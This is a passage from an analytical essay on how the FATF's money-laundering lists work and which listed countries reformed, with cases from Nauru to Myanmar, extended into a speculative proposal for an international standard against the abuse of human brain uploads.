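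Morse estimated how much this matters by comparing exports from listed countries with exports from others in the same region. Her draft puts the fall at 40.9 per cent in the summary and 53 per cent in the introduction. Both figures probably come from the same result. If she measured exports as a logarithm, a coefficient of −0.526 would mean a fall of 40.9 per cent, but reading it directly as a percentage would give 53.

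Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A country that exports 30 per cent of its GDP would lose 12 per cent of GDP, which is a depression. The earlier study of SWIFT records found that listed countries received only 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. Morse found the fall in exports only where foreign firms ran a high risk of expropriation or broken contracts. She takes this as evidence that trade finance is the cause, because buyers and sellers in those places rely most on banks. But those are also the countries where a coup or a war is most likely to wreck exports. A listing may well hurt trade, but the size of the effect is unknown.

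Migrants' families also lose money when banks close accounts. If the cost of sending $200 home rose from $12 to $18 (invented figures), a family that received money every month would lose $72 a year. The evidence on aid is mixed. Some suggests that aid falls during a listing and stays low afterwards, but donors may be reacting to the same corruption or fighting that led to the listing.

### Charities

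The FATF requires governments to stop terrorists from misusing charities, and some governments have used this requirement for other purposes. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response to a critical FATF evaluation. The law allowed the interior minister to suspend charity staff facing terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors had often brought against peaceful activists. The FATF hadn't asked for that power, but a government can make controlling its critics look more legitimate by citing an international body's demands.

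Charities also have trouble with banks. An aid agency in a war zone makes awkward payments to unfamiliar people, and its account earns the bank little, so a compliance officer sees it much like a small foreign bank.

The FATF rewrote its recommendation on charities in 2023, telling governments to concentrate on the few that run a real risk and to avoid disrupting the rest. Its action plans reflect the change. Five countries on the grey list (Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya and Lebanon) have items about charities in their plans, and every one of these items includes a warning against disrupting lawful work. Kenya has to revise its rules to prevent such disruption.

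In June 2026 the FATF also changed Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorists' assets, to include exemptions the UN Security Council had already made. An aid agency that has to pay a port fee to an official with links to a banned group should now be safer if the payment is necessary for humanitarian work. But the exemption permits such payments without requiring banks to process them, so a bank that expects to earn $500 a year from the agency can still refuse.

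### Whether the 2024 reform answers the objection

The FATF's main reply is its October 2024 decision to let most of the poorest countries wait, a change it estimated could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. It has since strengthened its first recommendation to encourage wider access to banking. It has also given observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of regulators from 83 developing economies.

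Recent listings can't confirm the estimate, because they followed evaluations done under the old rules. The four countries that joined the grey list in 2026, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq, were all evaluated in 2024. None of them is on the UN's list of least developed countries, as one would hope after the reform. Laos and Nepal, which were evaluated even earlier, were on the UN's list when the FATF grey-listed them in February 2025, four months after it announced the change.

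Removals have so far changed the grey list more than the new criteria have. Eight African countries left the list between October 2025 and October 2026, and only four remain. FATF removed the eight because they had finished their action plans, not because the criteria had changed.

Listings over the next few years could be misleading, because many of the first evaluations in the new round have been of FATF members, including Belgium, Malaysia, Canada and the United States. Fewer poor countries may join the list for a while simply because their turn hasn't come. A fair test would wait until evaluators have assessed many poor countries, then check how many received failing ratings and how many of those the FATF listed.

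If the estimate proves right, fewer weak states will suffer, which answers half of the objection. But strong states will be no more likely to be listed unless they fail the same tests that the United States has just passed. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, made this point on the day of the announcement. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he welcomes the attention to risk but wants higher standards for the financial centres that still help move illicit money.

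Sparing poor countries also does harm. The FATF says that illicit money hurts them most, because it drains away taxes that would have paid for schools and hospitals. Corrupt ministers have less to fear in a country that the FATF has decided not to pursue.

### Why unfairness weakens a list

A bank might not care whether the FATF is fair, because it uses the list to learn where it is likely to get into trouble, and a list that leaves out the United States can still be right about Myanmar. But unfair omissions also misdirect the bank's checks. A compliance officer who relies on the list will look closely at a furniture importer in Kenya and approve, with little scrutiny, a Delaware company whose owner nobody has recorded.

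Wrongly listing countries would do more harm than wrongly leaving them off. If the FATF listed countries to please its powerful members, a listing would reflect political favour and give banks no information about money laundering. This is why Morse emphasises that American allies have been on the lists. On present evidence, the FATF is much more open to criticism for the countries it omits than for those it lists, which may be why banks still use its lists.

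Governments are quicker to take offence, and the FATF needs more from them. They lend it evaluators, pass its standards into law and punish banks that ignore them. A finance minister in Nairobi who has to get an ownership register through a hostile parliament will now hear that the Americans are deleting theirs. Parliament may still pass the register for fear of the grey list, but officials who think the rule is a sham will have little reason to enforce it. Such resentment would lead to the compliance on paper that Case-Ruchala and Nance describe.

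A list of countries that shelter the abuse of uploads would probably have a worse version of this problem. A poor country can launder money with a few lawyers and a bank, but running thousands of human uploads takes data centres, and the United States and China have the most of those. Some of the most likely hosts would therefore be among the countries writing the rules. If one of them protected uploads well in ten respects out of eleven but let its army run copies of captured enemy officers, it would comfortably pass under thresholds like the FATF's. The drafters could prevent this by making a low rating on consent or cruelty enough by itself to trigger a review, but the countries with the most to lose from such a rule would have to agree to it.

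## Which countries changed after listing and which did not

Monaco left the grey list 28 months after joining it, while North Korea has defied countermeasures since 2011. The studies of lost money report averages, which don't capture this difference. Individual countries' histories show what kind of pressure came just before a change, and sometimes whether anything besides the law changed.

### The first list and Nauru's shell banks

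Of the 23 countries and territories on the FATF's first list, more than half had left by October 2002 and all by October 2006. The record is good, but the FATF mostly wanted new laws at the time, and a parliament with no objection can pass a law in weeks. Nauru is a harder test because complying meant giving up a source of income.

Nauru, a Pacific island with roughly 10,000 people, once had one of the highest incomes per head in the developing world from mining phosphate, according to the US Treasury Department's *Designation of Nauru and Ukraine as Primary Money Laundering Concerns* (2002). By 2002 the phosphate was running out, and waste, bad investments and fraud had used up most of the savings. The government raised money by selling licences for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. About 400 of them were nominally based in one 1,000-square-foot wooden building. Nauru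 commonly barred these banks from doing business with its own residents, and its law forbade bank staff to tell anyone about a transaction, even a government official.

Much of the money came from Russia. A deputy chairman of the Russian central bank said $70 billion had gone to Nauru in 1998, which is hard to believe, since Russia's total exports that year were $74 billion. Newspapers repeated the figure for years (van Fossen 2003, *Money Laundering, Global Financial Instability, and Tax Havens in the Pacific Islands*). In November 1999 four large banks, including the Bank of New York and Deutsche Bank, reportedly stopped all dollar transactions with Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu.

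Banks cut off Vanuatu seven months before the FATF published any list. This supports Morse's claim that banks will cut off a country to protect themselves, but also shows that a newspaper scandal can prompt them to do so just as well as a list can. Tom Bayer, a banker who went to the United States to argue Vanuatu's case, thought the banks had picked small, distant places where they did hardly any business. That would fit the critics' complaint that weak countries make convenient targets.

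The three governments reacted differently. Vanuatu's delegation took files on the country's laws to the banks and American officials, and the government let foreign examiners in. The four banks dropped their ban, but some correspondent banks that had copied it still refused Vanuatu's business more than a year and a half later. Palau sued the Bank of New York but also asked for American advice and passed new banking laws. Nauru's president, René Harris, asked a *Washington Post* reporter "What's it got to do with you?" and hung up. Nauru reportedly wanted $10 million from the United States to reform.

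### What closed the shell banks

The FATF put Nauru on its first list in June 2000, and the United States later threatened the island directly. The order of events helps separate the effects of the listing from those of the threat.

| Date | Pressure | What Nauru did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | The FATF lists Nauru | Passed a law against money laundering in August 2001 that did not apply to the shell banks |
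| September to December 2001 | The FATF rejects the law and then calls for countermeasures | Amended the law in December 2001 but still did not properly supervise the shell banks |
| December 2002 | The US Treasury announces that it intends to cut off every bank licensed in Nauru except the central bank | Reportedly outlawed offshore banking by April 2003 |
| June 2003 | The FATF meets Nauru's government | Revoked 139 licences and kept one |
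| 2003 to 2004 | Countermeasures continue, and the American threat stands | Made the remaining offshore licences expire for good |

As Case-Ruchala and Nance would expect, Nauru passed a law and then amended it, but the shell banks kept operating for two and a half years after the listing. Nauru then outlawed them within about four months of the Treasury's announcement. In April 2003, RNZ's *US pressure said to have led to Nauru dropping passport sales* (2003) relayed an Australian newspaper's report that Washington had forced the change after the Bali bombing because it feared that terrorists would use the banks. Nauru's leaders also hoped for enough aid to avoid bankruptcy, though the American government denied promising any.

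The list still mattered. The Treasury based its decision partly on the FATF's findings, and Nauru cancelled the 139 licences a week after meeting the FATF, hoping to get off the list, according to RNZ's *Nauru revokes 139 offshore banking licenses* (2003). Most likely, American pressure determined when Nauru gave in, while the FATF supplied much of the case against it and the conditions for removing it from the list.

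The Treasury's ban never took effect. FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Against the Republic of Nauru* (2008) shows that the Treasury proposed it in April 2003 and withdrew the proposal five years later. Nauru therefore gave up its business under a threat that the Treasury never carried out, which supports the theory that governments comply out of fear. But Nauru feared one powerful government, and the threat had some force. FinCEN reminded American banks that another law already required them to close any account they held for a foreign shell bank, including Nauru's.

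The FATF took Nauru off the list in October 2005 because the shell banks had gone. At about that time, however, investigators at the International Chamber of Commerce warned that several of them seemed to be operating again and disguising where they came from. A shell bank has no office to close, so it can carry on without a licence. A company that had copied its brain files abroad before Hosta closed it could carry on in much the same way.

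### Countermeasures before Iran and North Korea

The FATF called for countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar while its first list was in force. Under the present system, only Iran and North Korea have faced them.

The FATF gave Ukraine until 15 December 2002 to pass a proper law against money laundering. Parliament passed one on 28 November, and the president signed it nine days later. The FATF found the law inadequate, partly because it was unclear whether the new financial intelligence unit could share information with the police, and called for countermeasures. The US Treasury prepared to demand extra records on dealings with Ukraine. Ukraine then amended the law. The FATF withdrew its call in February 2003 and took Ukraine off the list a year later. Nauru and Myanmar faced countermeasures until October 2004.

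All three countries left the list, so countermeasures have a better record than the cases of North Korea and Iran suggest. But the early demands were easier to meet. Ukraine needed to correct a statute, and in 2003 nobody rated its courts on how many money launderers they convicted.

### Pakistan

The FATF grey-listed Pakistan in June 2018 over terrorist financing. The complaint had a factual basis, since Pakistan had allowed Hafiz Saeed, who led a group under UN sanctions, to enter mainstream politics. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai. Critics still have a reason to suspect political motives, because The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that the United States led the campaign to list Pakistan.

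Pakistan's action plan had 27 items. The deadline was October 2019, according to The Free Press Journal's *Terror financing*, and Pakistan missed it. A timeline by Islamabad Scene shows that Pakistan had finished 21 items by October 2020 and all but three by February 2021. That June, the FATF kept Pakistan on the list because Pakistani courts had convicted too few people, and gave it a second plan with seven more items.

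The items that Pakistan left until last affected powerful people. An expert quoted in The Quint called them the most ambitious because they required convicting several terrorists whom the UN had named. According to Dawn's *There and back again*, a court convicted Saeed in November 2020, and he received a further sentence of 33 years in April 2022. Two months later the FATF found that Pakistan had completed all 34 items. Inspectors visited in late August, according to the Basel Institute on Governance, and Pakistan left the list on 21 October 2022, three years after its original deadline. In a statement that the Daily Times reprinted, the FATF acknowledged that Pakistan had finished the second plan early.

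Long prison sentences for well-connected militants are more than compliance on paper. But a government can also hold a few trials to satisfy foreign evaluators while the same groups go on collecting money under other names. Pakistan has stayed off both lists since then, which is mildly reassuring.

Pakistan had a financial reason to persist because it depends on foreign loans. The Diplomat's *Pakistan Comes Off the FATF Grey List. Can It Stay the Course?* (2022) predicted that removal from the list would help it borrow. Diplomacy may have helped too. The Quint noted that the United States had recently offered to help modernise Pakistan's F-16 fighters, a sign that relations were improving as the FATF decided whether to remove Pakistan.

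### South Africa, Nigeria and Monaco

FATF put South Africa and Nigeria on its grey list in February 2023 and removed them in October 2025, after 32 months. It removed Burkina Faso and Mozambique at the same meeting. All four had finished their action plans and passed an on-site visit. Among other things, South Africa had to investigate and prosecute more cases of complex money laundering, which takes trained detectives and prosecutors as well as laws.

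It was the third time Nigeria had left a FATF list, after leaving the first list in 2006 and the grey list in 2013. Nigeria can evidently complete a plan, but it and other countries have been listed again after leaving, so it is unclear how much of their earlier reforms lasted.

Monaco had advantages that few listed countries have. It is rich, its government can hire specialists, and much of its economy consists of banking, property and foreign investment. *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026) reports that the FATF credited it with progress on the parts of its plan that new laws alone could not achieve, such as punishing firms and seizing property. Monaco's practices therefore changed, at least by the FATF's measures.

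Monaco is still under pressure because it remains on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries, and only a formal decision by the European Commission can remove it. A French bank may therefore keep treating a customer in Monaco as high-risk for months after the FATF says it is satisfied.

### Vietnam

Vietnam has been on the grey list since June 2023 and has moved so slowly that the FATF put it on notice in October 2026, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). It should have been an easy case for market enforcement, because its government is strong, its exports are worth most of its GDP, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that listing costs more in countries that trade heavily.

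Perhaps the losses fall on people who are unlikely to press the government for reform. A foreign company that builds a factory in Vietnam probably cares more about wages and tariffs than about how the country supervises its estate agents, and a state-owned bank may be less willing than a private one to campaign against its own government. Or the government may have decided that it can tolerate the grey list as long as nothing worse follows.

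Thailand was also slow to act until the FATF moved it to a harsher category. If Vietnam now does in a few months what it did not do in three years, the threat of escalation will look more important than the ordinary effects of being on the grey list.

### North Korea and Iran

The situation in North Korea has worsened since the FATF called for countermeasures. The FATF warned in *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* that the country's links with the international financial system had increased. North Korea hides behind front companies, shell companies and joint ventures in other states. Its money has also become harder to trace because the UN panel of experts that tracked sanctions breaches lost its mandate in 2024.

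The usual reform plan would not help much with North Korea. The FATF wants the government to stop financing nuclear weapons, which the government regards as essential to its survival. Countermeasures may make the weapons programme more expensive, but they are unlikely to change the government's mind.

Iran is a less hopeless case because it has negotiated. In June 2016, a few months after the nuclear deal lifted many sanctions, it made a political commitment to an action plan. The plan expired in January 2018 with much of the work undone. In October 2019 the FATF asked countries to supervise the branches of Iranian banks more closely, report more transactions with Iran and require stricter audits, and in February 2020 it called for full countermeasures.

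In 2025 Iran ratified the Palermo Convention, the UN treaty against organised crime, nine years after it had agreed to the plan. The FATF found its reservations "overly broad" and noted that most of the plan was unfinished. Iran also passed a law in October on joining the UN convention against terrorist financing, The Tribune reported. It sent the FATF another update in November, but the FATF (2026) saw no material change in the status of the plan. The FATF named two specific countermeasures in its October 2025 statement, and by October 2026 there were four, according to Newsroom America.

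Iran remains on the blacklist partly because its law exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism" from its ban on financing terrorism, and the FATF wants the exemption removed. Iran arms and pays groups that it would describe in those words, such as Hezbollah, so removing the exemption would outlaw part of its own foreign policy. Iran would also gain little, because American sanctions would still keep most foreign banks away. It keeps ratifying treaties anyway, which suggests that some of its officials badly want to get off the list but are unwilling to do what the FATF asks.

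### Myanmar

Myanmar left FATF lists in 2006 and 2016, then agreed to its present action plan in February 2020. The army seized power a year later. By October 2022 the government had still not dealt with most of the plan's items, so the FATF blacklisted the country.

The FATF's threats to go further have not worked well. In October 2025 it said it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2026. In May, a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) gave the deadline as June. In October, Myanmar still faced only enhanced due diligence. A government can satisfy a demand for "further progress" with very small steps, and the FATF had already given Myanmar credit for taking better care of seized property. The FATF may also have had good reason to hold back, since Myanmar was recovering from an earthquake and countermeasures could have obstructed relief money,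 which the FATF had asked banks to let through.

Myanmar's scam compounds worry other countries more than any other part of its economy. Gangs hold trafficked workers there and force them to defraud strangers online. Many of the compounds are near the Thai border, on land controlled by militias that side with the army. The compounds resemble Hosta's company more than any other business that has led the FATF to press a government, because captives do the work, the money comes from abroad, and the people who control the territory take a share.

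Myanmar's unfinished items in October 2025 included investigating money laundering in line with the country's risks, working with foreign police and seizing more criminal property. Doing all this in earnest would mean taking on the compounds and the militias that profit from them, which the army has a strong reason to avoid because it needs those militias in a civil war. China had more success by pressing the armed groups along its border. In late 2023 those groups and the authorities handed over tens of thousands of suspects, though other compounds near Thailand kept operating. As in Nauru, pressure from a powerful state with a direct interest achieved something that listing had not.

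### What separates the reformers from the rest

The table grades the countries on four factors that might explain the results. The grades are rough judgements. The table includes Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo because both have weak governments but only one is still on the list.

| Country | Need for foreign banks | Ability to carry out reforms | Official income from the abuse | State's own part in it | Result by October 2026 |
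|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | High | High | Some | Low | Left after 28 months |
| South Africa | High | Fairly high | Low | Some corrupt officials | Left after 32 months |
| Nigeria | Fairly high | Medium | Low | Some corrupt officials | Left after 32 months |
| DR Congo | Medium | Low | Low | Some corrupt officials | Left after 48 months |
| Pakistan | High | Medium | Low | Tolerated militants | Left after 52 months |
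| Nauru | High | Low | High | Sold the licences | Left after 64 months |
| Vietnam | High | High | Unclear | Unclear | On the grey list after 40 months |
| Haiti | High | Very low | Low | Some corrupt officials | On the grey list after 64 months |
| Myanmar | Fairly low | Low | High | Protects allies who profit | On the black list |
| Iran | Low | High | Low | Funds armed groups | On the black list |
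| North Korea | Low | High where it wants to | High | Runs it | On the black list |

A government's capacity seems to affect how long reform takes more than whether it happens. In October 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had missed every deadline in its plan and was fighting a war in the east, but it left the list a year later. Burkina Faso completed its plan despite two coups in 2022. Haiti may have too little government for any plan to work, but Iran and North Korea can organise large efforts when they choose to, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to explain why they haven't reformed.

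Income from the abuse does not determine whether a country changes after listing, either. Nauru needed the licence fees more than almost any government needs its illicit income, but it gave them up when the United States threatened measures that would cost it even more.

A clearer difference between the countries that changed and those that did not is whether the state itself takes part in the abuse. Outside pressure can usually get a government to police others, but it is harder to make a government police itself. In all three black-listed countries, the people in power run the activity, pay for it or protect those who do. Pakistan is a partial case. Its army has long been accused of sheltering militants, and the country was slowest on the items that affected them.

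However, the same three countries also have the least to lose from a listing. Other sanctions had already cut Iran and North Korea off from most foreign banks, and sanctions also restrict Myanmar's leaders. A supporter of Morse's theory could therefore argue that these countries hold out because they have little access to foreign finance left to lose. Pakistan is the only country in the table that both tolerated the abuse for reasons of state and badly needed foreign money. It did reform, slowly, which suggests that dependence on foreign money can overcome a moderate degree of state involvement. Testing whether it can also overcome a high degree would require a case in which a government ran the abuse itself and depended on foreign banks.

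Market enforcement looks like an incomplete explanation for these cases. Nauru's shell banks survived a boycott by four large banks and then two and a half years of the country being on the FATF's list, and Vietnam has been slow to reform despite its trade. Fear better explains why Nauru gave in, though the country it feared was the United States. The view that listing produces compliance on paper fits Nauru's first two laws and Iran's treaties, but in both cases the FATF noticed and refused to accept them. Countries can mislead the FATF more easily about whether a reform will last than about whether a statute contains the required provisions.

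Nauru is an encouraging precedent if Hosta only collects the company's fees, but if a ministry owns the servers, listing has so far failed in every comparable case.

### How far to trust the pattern

These selected cases probably make the pattern look neater than it is. The failures are all the countries now on the black list, but the reformers are only a handful of the dozens that have left the grey list, and they are better known than most. Whoever graded the cases also already knew the results, and could easily find signs of state involvement in a country that refused to reform or overlook them in one that reformed.

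The last column can also mislead, because a country can stay on a list for reasons other than failing to reform. Syria and Yemen have been on the FATF's lists since 2010. By 2014 both had substantially finished their action plans, at least on paper, but they stayed listed because their wars made it too dangerous for the FATF to send inspectors. A researcher who counted them as resisting for sixteen years would be mistaking a delayed inspection for a refusal to reform.

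## Whether states could agree on a standard for digital minds and inspect one another against it

When the FATF published its first list in 2000, its members had worked for ten years with an agreed set of recommendations. A 1988 United Nations convention also required states to outlaw the laundering of drug money, so a listed government could complain about its treatment but could hardly argue that laundering was acceptable.

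No treaty makes the abuse of digital minds a crime. Before governments could blacklist a country for sheltering the abuse of uploads, they would have to agree that running a stolen copy, or tormenting one, is a crime. Philosophers disagree about whether a tormented copy is a victim, and four American states have passed laws that would probably stop a court from treating it as a person.

### Whether an upload can be a victim

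Anders Sandberg considered animals first, because scientists will probably emulate a mouse before they emulate a person. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014), he proposed a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, without first having to prove that it is conscious. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, he argued, then so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*). He also worried that people could copy, edit or erase human emulations at will, according to Gizmodo.

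In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that a being's moral status does not depend on what it runs on or how it came to exist. On this view, tormenting an upload is about as bad as tormenting a person. They liken the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking, but do not object to digital minds that live well and consent to their work. They offer all these claims tentatively, without endorsing them.

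*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that if one being deserves less consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. A faithful upload of a person would have the same childhood memories, plans and fears as the original, so anyone who wants to treat it worse has to identify such a difference.

Sceptics argue that digital minds lack consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, because minds depend on the physical powers of brains. By this reasoning, simulating a brain in severe pain hurts nobody, just as simulating a storm gets nobody wet.

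The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, concerned about the risk of suffering, called in *Artificial suffering* (2021) for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument rests on a category error.

The table gives what seems to follow from each view.

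| View | Running a copy without the person's consent | Making a copy suffer | Running a willing, well-treated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Shulman | Close to kidnapping | About as bad as hurting a person | Acceptable |
| Metzinger | Forbidden until 2050 | Forbidden until 2050 | Forbidden until 2050 |
| Software cannot be conscious | Wrongs the person copied | Hurts nobody directly | Acceptable |

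*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the American laws, says experts disagree about whether consciousness needs biology and seem unlikely to agree soon. But all three views give a reason to forbid running a copy without consent.

### American laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood, which both people and corporations have, is the ability to hold rights and duties. Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills that would deny it to AI or restrict AI's legal status in related ways. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed another such bill by 94 votes to 2.

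The sponsors of state bills denying AI personhood do not seem to have been thinking about uploads. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and the debate then was mostly about rights for animals and the environment. Later sponsors had chatbots in mind. Cody Maynard of Oklahoma told a reporter that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, has appealed to the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image.

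Courts go by the wording, though, and the wording is broad.

| State | Status | Relevant wording | Does it cover uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | A "person" does not include "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | Almost certainly |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No legal personhood for AI or "an inanimate object" | Probably |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | A "person" does not include AI or "an inanimate object" | Probably |
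| Ohio | Bill, not enacted by September 2026 | AI is "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Almost certainly |

Neither Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) nor North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an upload could argue that a copied human mind is not artificial and that something that pleads for its life is not inanimate. That argument would be hard to win. Utah defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens, and Thomsen, who campaigned for the North Dakota law, told senators in *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361* (2023) that rights belong to "a living biological person". Tennessee's first draft had a similar definition, but the Senate replaced it with the list of excluded machines and programs, according to LegiList's *SB 837*.

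Ohio's bill would be the worst for uploads. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" of state law. It would define an AI system's "owner" to include anyone who controls or operates it, so a thief who ran a stolen upload would qualify. The owner would have to prevent the system from harming people, but would have no duty to avoid harming the system.

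A state can deny legal personhood to digital minds and still outlaw cruelty to them. Utah's ban on legal personhood also covers animals, yet the state punishes people who torture them, and it could protect uploads in the same way. Legislatures can repeal such bans, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates their effect when it says they close the question permanently. Until they are repealed, however, these bans stop judges from recognising an upload as a person, and they show how American negotiators would have to answer a proposed treaty on the rights of digital minds.

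### A narrower agreement about copies of people

An upload differs from other digital minds because it copies a particular person, and most governments already protect people from some kinds of copying. A legislator who is certain that no program can feel anything may still object when a company runs ten thousand copies of a constituent's brain, because the copies contain his passwords, medical history and private opinions. The company has wronged him whether or not the copies can feel.

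Tennessee denies that software can be a person but still lets people sue anyone who knowingly distributes their voice or likeness without permission, or who supplies a tool made mainly for that purpose, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick. In April 2026, Missouri's House passed penalties for sharing intimate digital depictions of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The House had also received *HB 2286*, a personhood ban that closely follows Utah's. The Tennessee and Missouri protections cover copies of a person's voice or image, and copying a whole mind takes much more from a person than copying a voice.

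Governments would also have selfish reasons to agree. A copy of someone's mind could impersonate that person to a bank or persuade their children to send money. If spies obtained a scan of a general, they could question copies until one talked, and restart any that refused. To protect its own generals, a state might promise not to do this to other countries' generals, much as states accept rules on prisoners of war. But a copy, unlike a prisoner, can be hidden indefinitely, so states would be strongly tempted to cheat.

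The UN Convention against Torture, which more than 170 states have joined, could be a model for the rest of the standard. It obliges them to make torture a crime, investigate it promptly, prosecute or extradite suspects and give victims redress. But it only covers torture that officials commit or tolerate, and its drafters had living people in mind, so it would need a companion treaty for uploads. Even people who doubt that uploads can suffer might support one, because abusing an upload can also hurt living people. For example, a gang could send a woman recordings of her copy screaming and demand a ransom.

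### Where the narrower agreement runs into trouble

Consent protects the person who gives it, but that person might be careless about their copies. Someone short of money could sell a company the right to run their scan for any purpose, and the company could then create a million workers who wake up already bound by the deal. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, because employers would seek out unusually compliant people whose copies could form "an enormous exploited underclass". The ban on cruelty would therefore have to apply regardless of what the original person had signed, and sceptics have the least reason to want that rule.

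The two rationales also lead to opposite remedies. The police should delete a stolen upload if it is stolen data, but if it is a person, deleting it would kill the victim. Negotiators could define the crimes without saying which it is, but they would have to decide before telling the police what to do with a seized server.

A treaty limited to uploads would give abusers a reason to choose victims it did not cover. Hosta's company could edit its copies, or blend two people, until the result was no longer any particular person. It could also switch to minds built from scratch, which may one day greatly outnumber uploads. Bostrom and Shulman would call it unfair to leave such minds out.

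Supporters of Metzinger's moratorium might object that rules for running uploads would make the practice respectable. Others think even Bostrom and Shulman are too conventional. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes their list for adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that the Declaration does not fit. In reply, one reader worried that such a list "might actually be the limit of what humanity can coordinate around".

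On current evidence, states could agree on less than that. A treaty covering only copies of people would leave out most of what Bostrom and Shulman want, but unlike any broader proposal, it could win votes from legislators who think AI deserves no more rights than a hammer. Governments could extend it later, as they extended the FATF's remit from drug money to terrorist financing, but there is a risk that they wouldn't.

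### A draft standard

No government or organisation seems to have proposed such a text. The one below is an illustration, and most of its duties are modelled on the torture convention.

1. An upload is a program that reproduces an identifiable person's brain closely enough to share that person's memories and character. It remains an upload after editing if it keeps a substantial part of them.
2. Anyone who makes, sells, keeps or runs an upload without the recorded consent of the person copied commits a crime. Consent covers only the uses it names.
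3. Anyone who deliberately puts an upload into a state that would be severe pain or distress in a human brain commits a crime, even if the person copied agreed to it.
4. The state licenses data centres that can run uploads, inspects them without notice and investigates every credible complaint, including one from an upload.
5. The state prosecutes or extradites suspects, and preserves and shares evidence when another state asks for it.
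6. When the police find an abused upload, they stop the abuse, save the upload as it is and appoint a guardian for it. Nobody erases it before a court has heard the guardian. Offenders pay compensation.
7. These rules bind armies and intelligence agencies too.

The rule on cruelty borrows Sandberg's analogy. A prosecutor would have to show that the simulated brain was in a state that is agony in a living brain, but would not have to show that the upload felt anything. A government that doubts machine consciousness could therefore sign without changing its position. Medical researchers would dislike the rule, because simulating chronic pain in an uploaded copy of a volunteer might help them find a cure. Negotiators could add an exception for research, but Hosta's company would then claim to be a laboratory to qualify for it.

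States could compromise on the remedy by saving rescued uploads instead of erasing them. The sceptics would pay for some storage, which is much cheaper than running the copies, and the others would avoid being party to mass killing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar for early AI systems, which developers could store now and compensate later.

### How evaluators would rate Hosta

Suppose Hosta's government likes the company's fees and has passed an Upload Protection Act to calm its critics. Foreign evaluators arrive to assess the country against the draft standard, using the FATF's two rating scales, one for laws and one for results.

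| Requirement | Hosta's law | Technical compliance | What the evaluators find | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on copying without consent | Companies must file a declaration of consent for each copy | Partially compliant | Thousands of declarations, none of them checked | Low |
| Ban on cruelty | Up to ten years in prison | Compliant | No investigations | Low |
| Inspection | Inspectors may enter data centres after a week's notice | Partially compliant | Three inspectors and no visits | Low |
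| Co-operation | Extradition and sharing of evidence | Compliant | One reply to 14 foreign requests | Low |
| Help for victims | Nothing on what happens to seized copies | Non-compliant | No copies rescued | Low |
| Rules for the state | The army is exempt | Non-compliant | No access to military servers | Low |

The evaluators have seen no tormented copies, but they give Hosta a low rating for preventing abuse because it cannot show that anyone has looked for cruelty. This works only if the country bears the burden of proof, as it does in FATF evaluations.

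If Hosta were simply unable to police the company, it would have no relevant laws and would get the lowest rating for everything. Its ratings would be worse than those of a Hosta that protects the company on purpose, even though its government might welcome foreign inspectors. Some critics think the FATF punishes weakness in a similar way.

The version of Hosta whose ministry owns the servers might get the best evaluation of all. It could adopt the draft standard word for word, jail two hobbyists who had bought stolen scans, and show the evaluators every civilian data centre while the ministry's copies worked in a military bunker. The evaluation would then be least informative about the kind of government that has proved hardest to influence by listing.

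### What it means when a country reports no cases

Money laundering usually leaves bank records, and often somebody has complained about the crime that produced the money. An upload cannot go to the police, and nobody reports it missing, since the person it was copied from may be at home and unaware that the copy exists. A country with no prosecutions may therefore have no abuse, or may be failing to find it.

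How much the absence of cases should reassure the evaluators depends on how good the police are. Let *p* be the chance of abuse that the evaluators would have guessed beforehand, and *d* the chance that the police would catch at least one case if there was any. If the police report none, the chance that abuse is going on becomes:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

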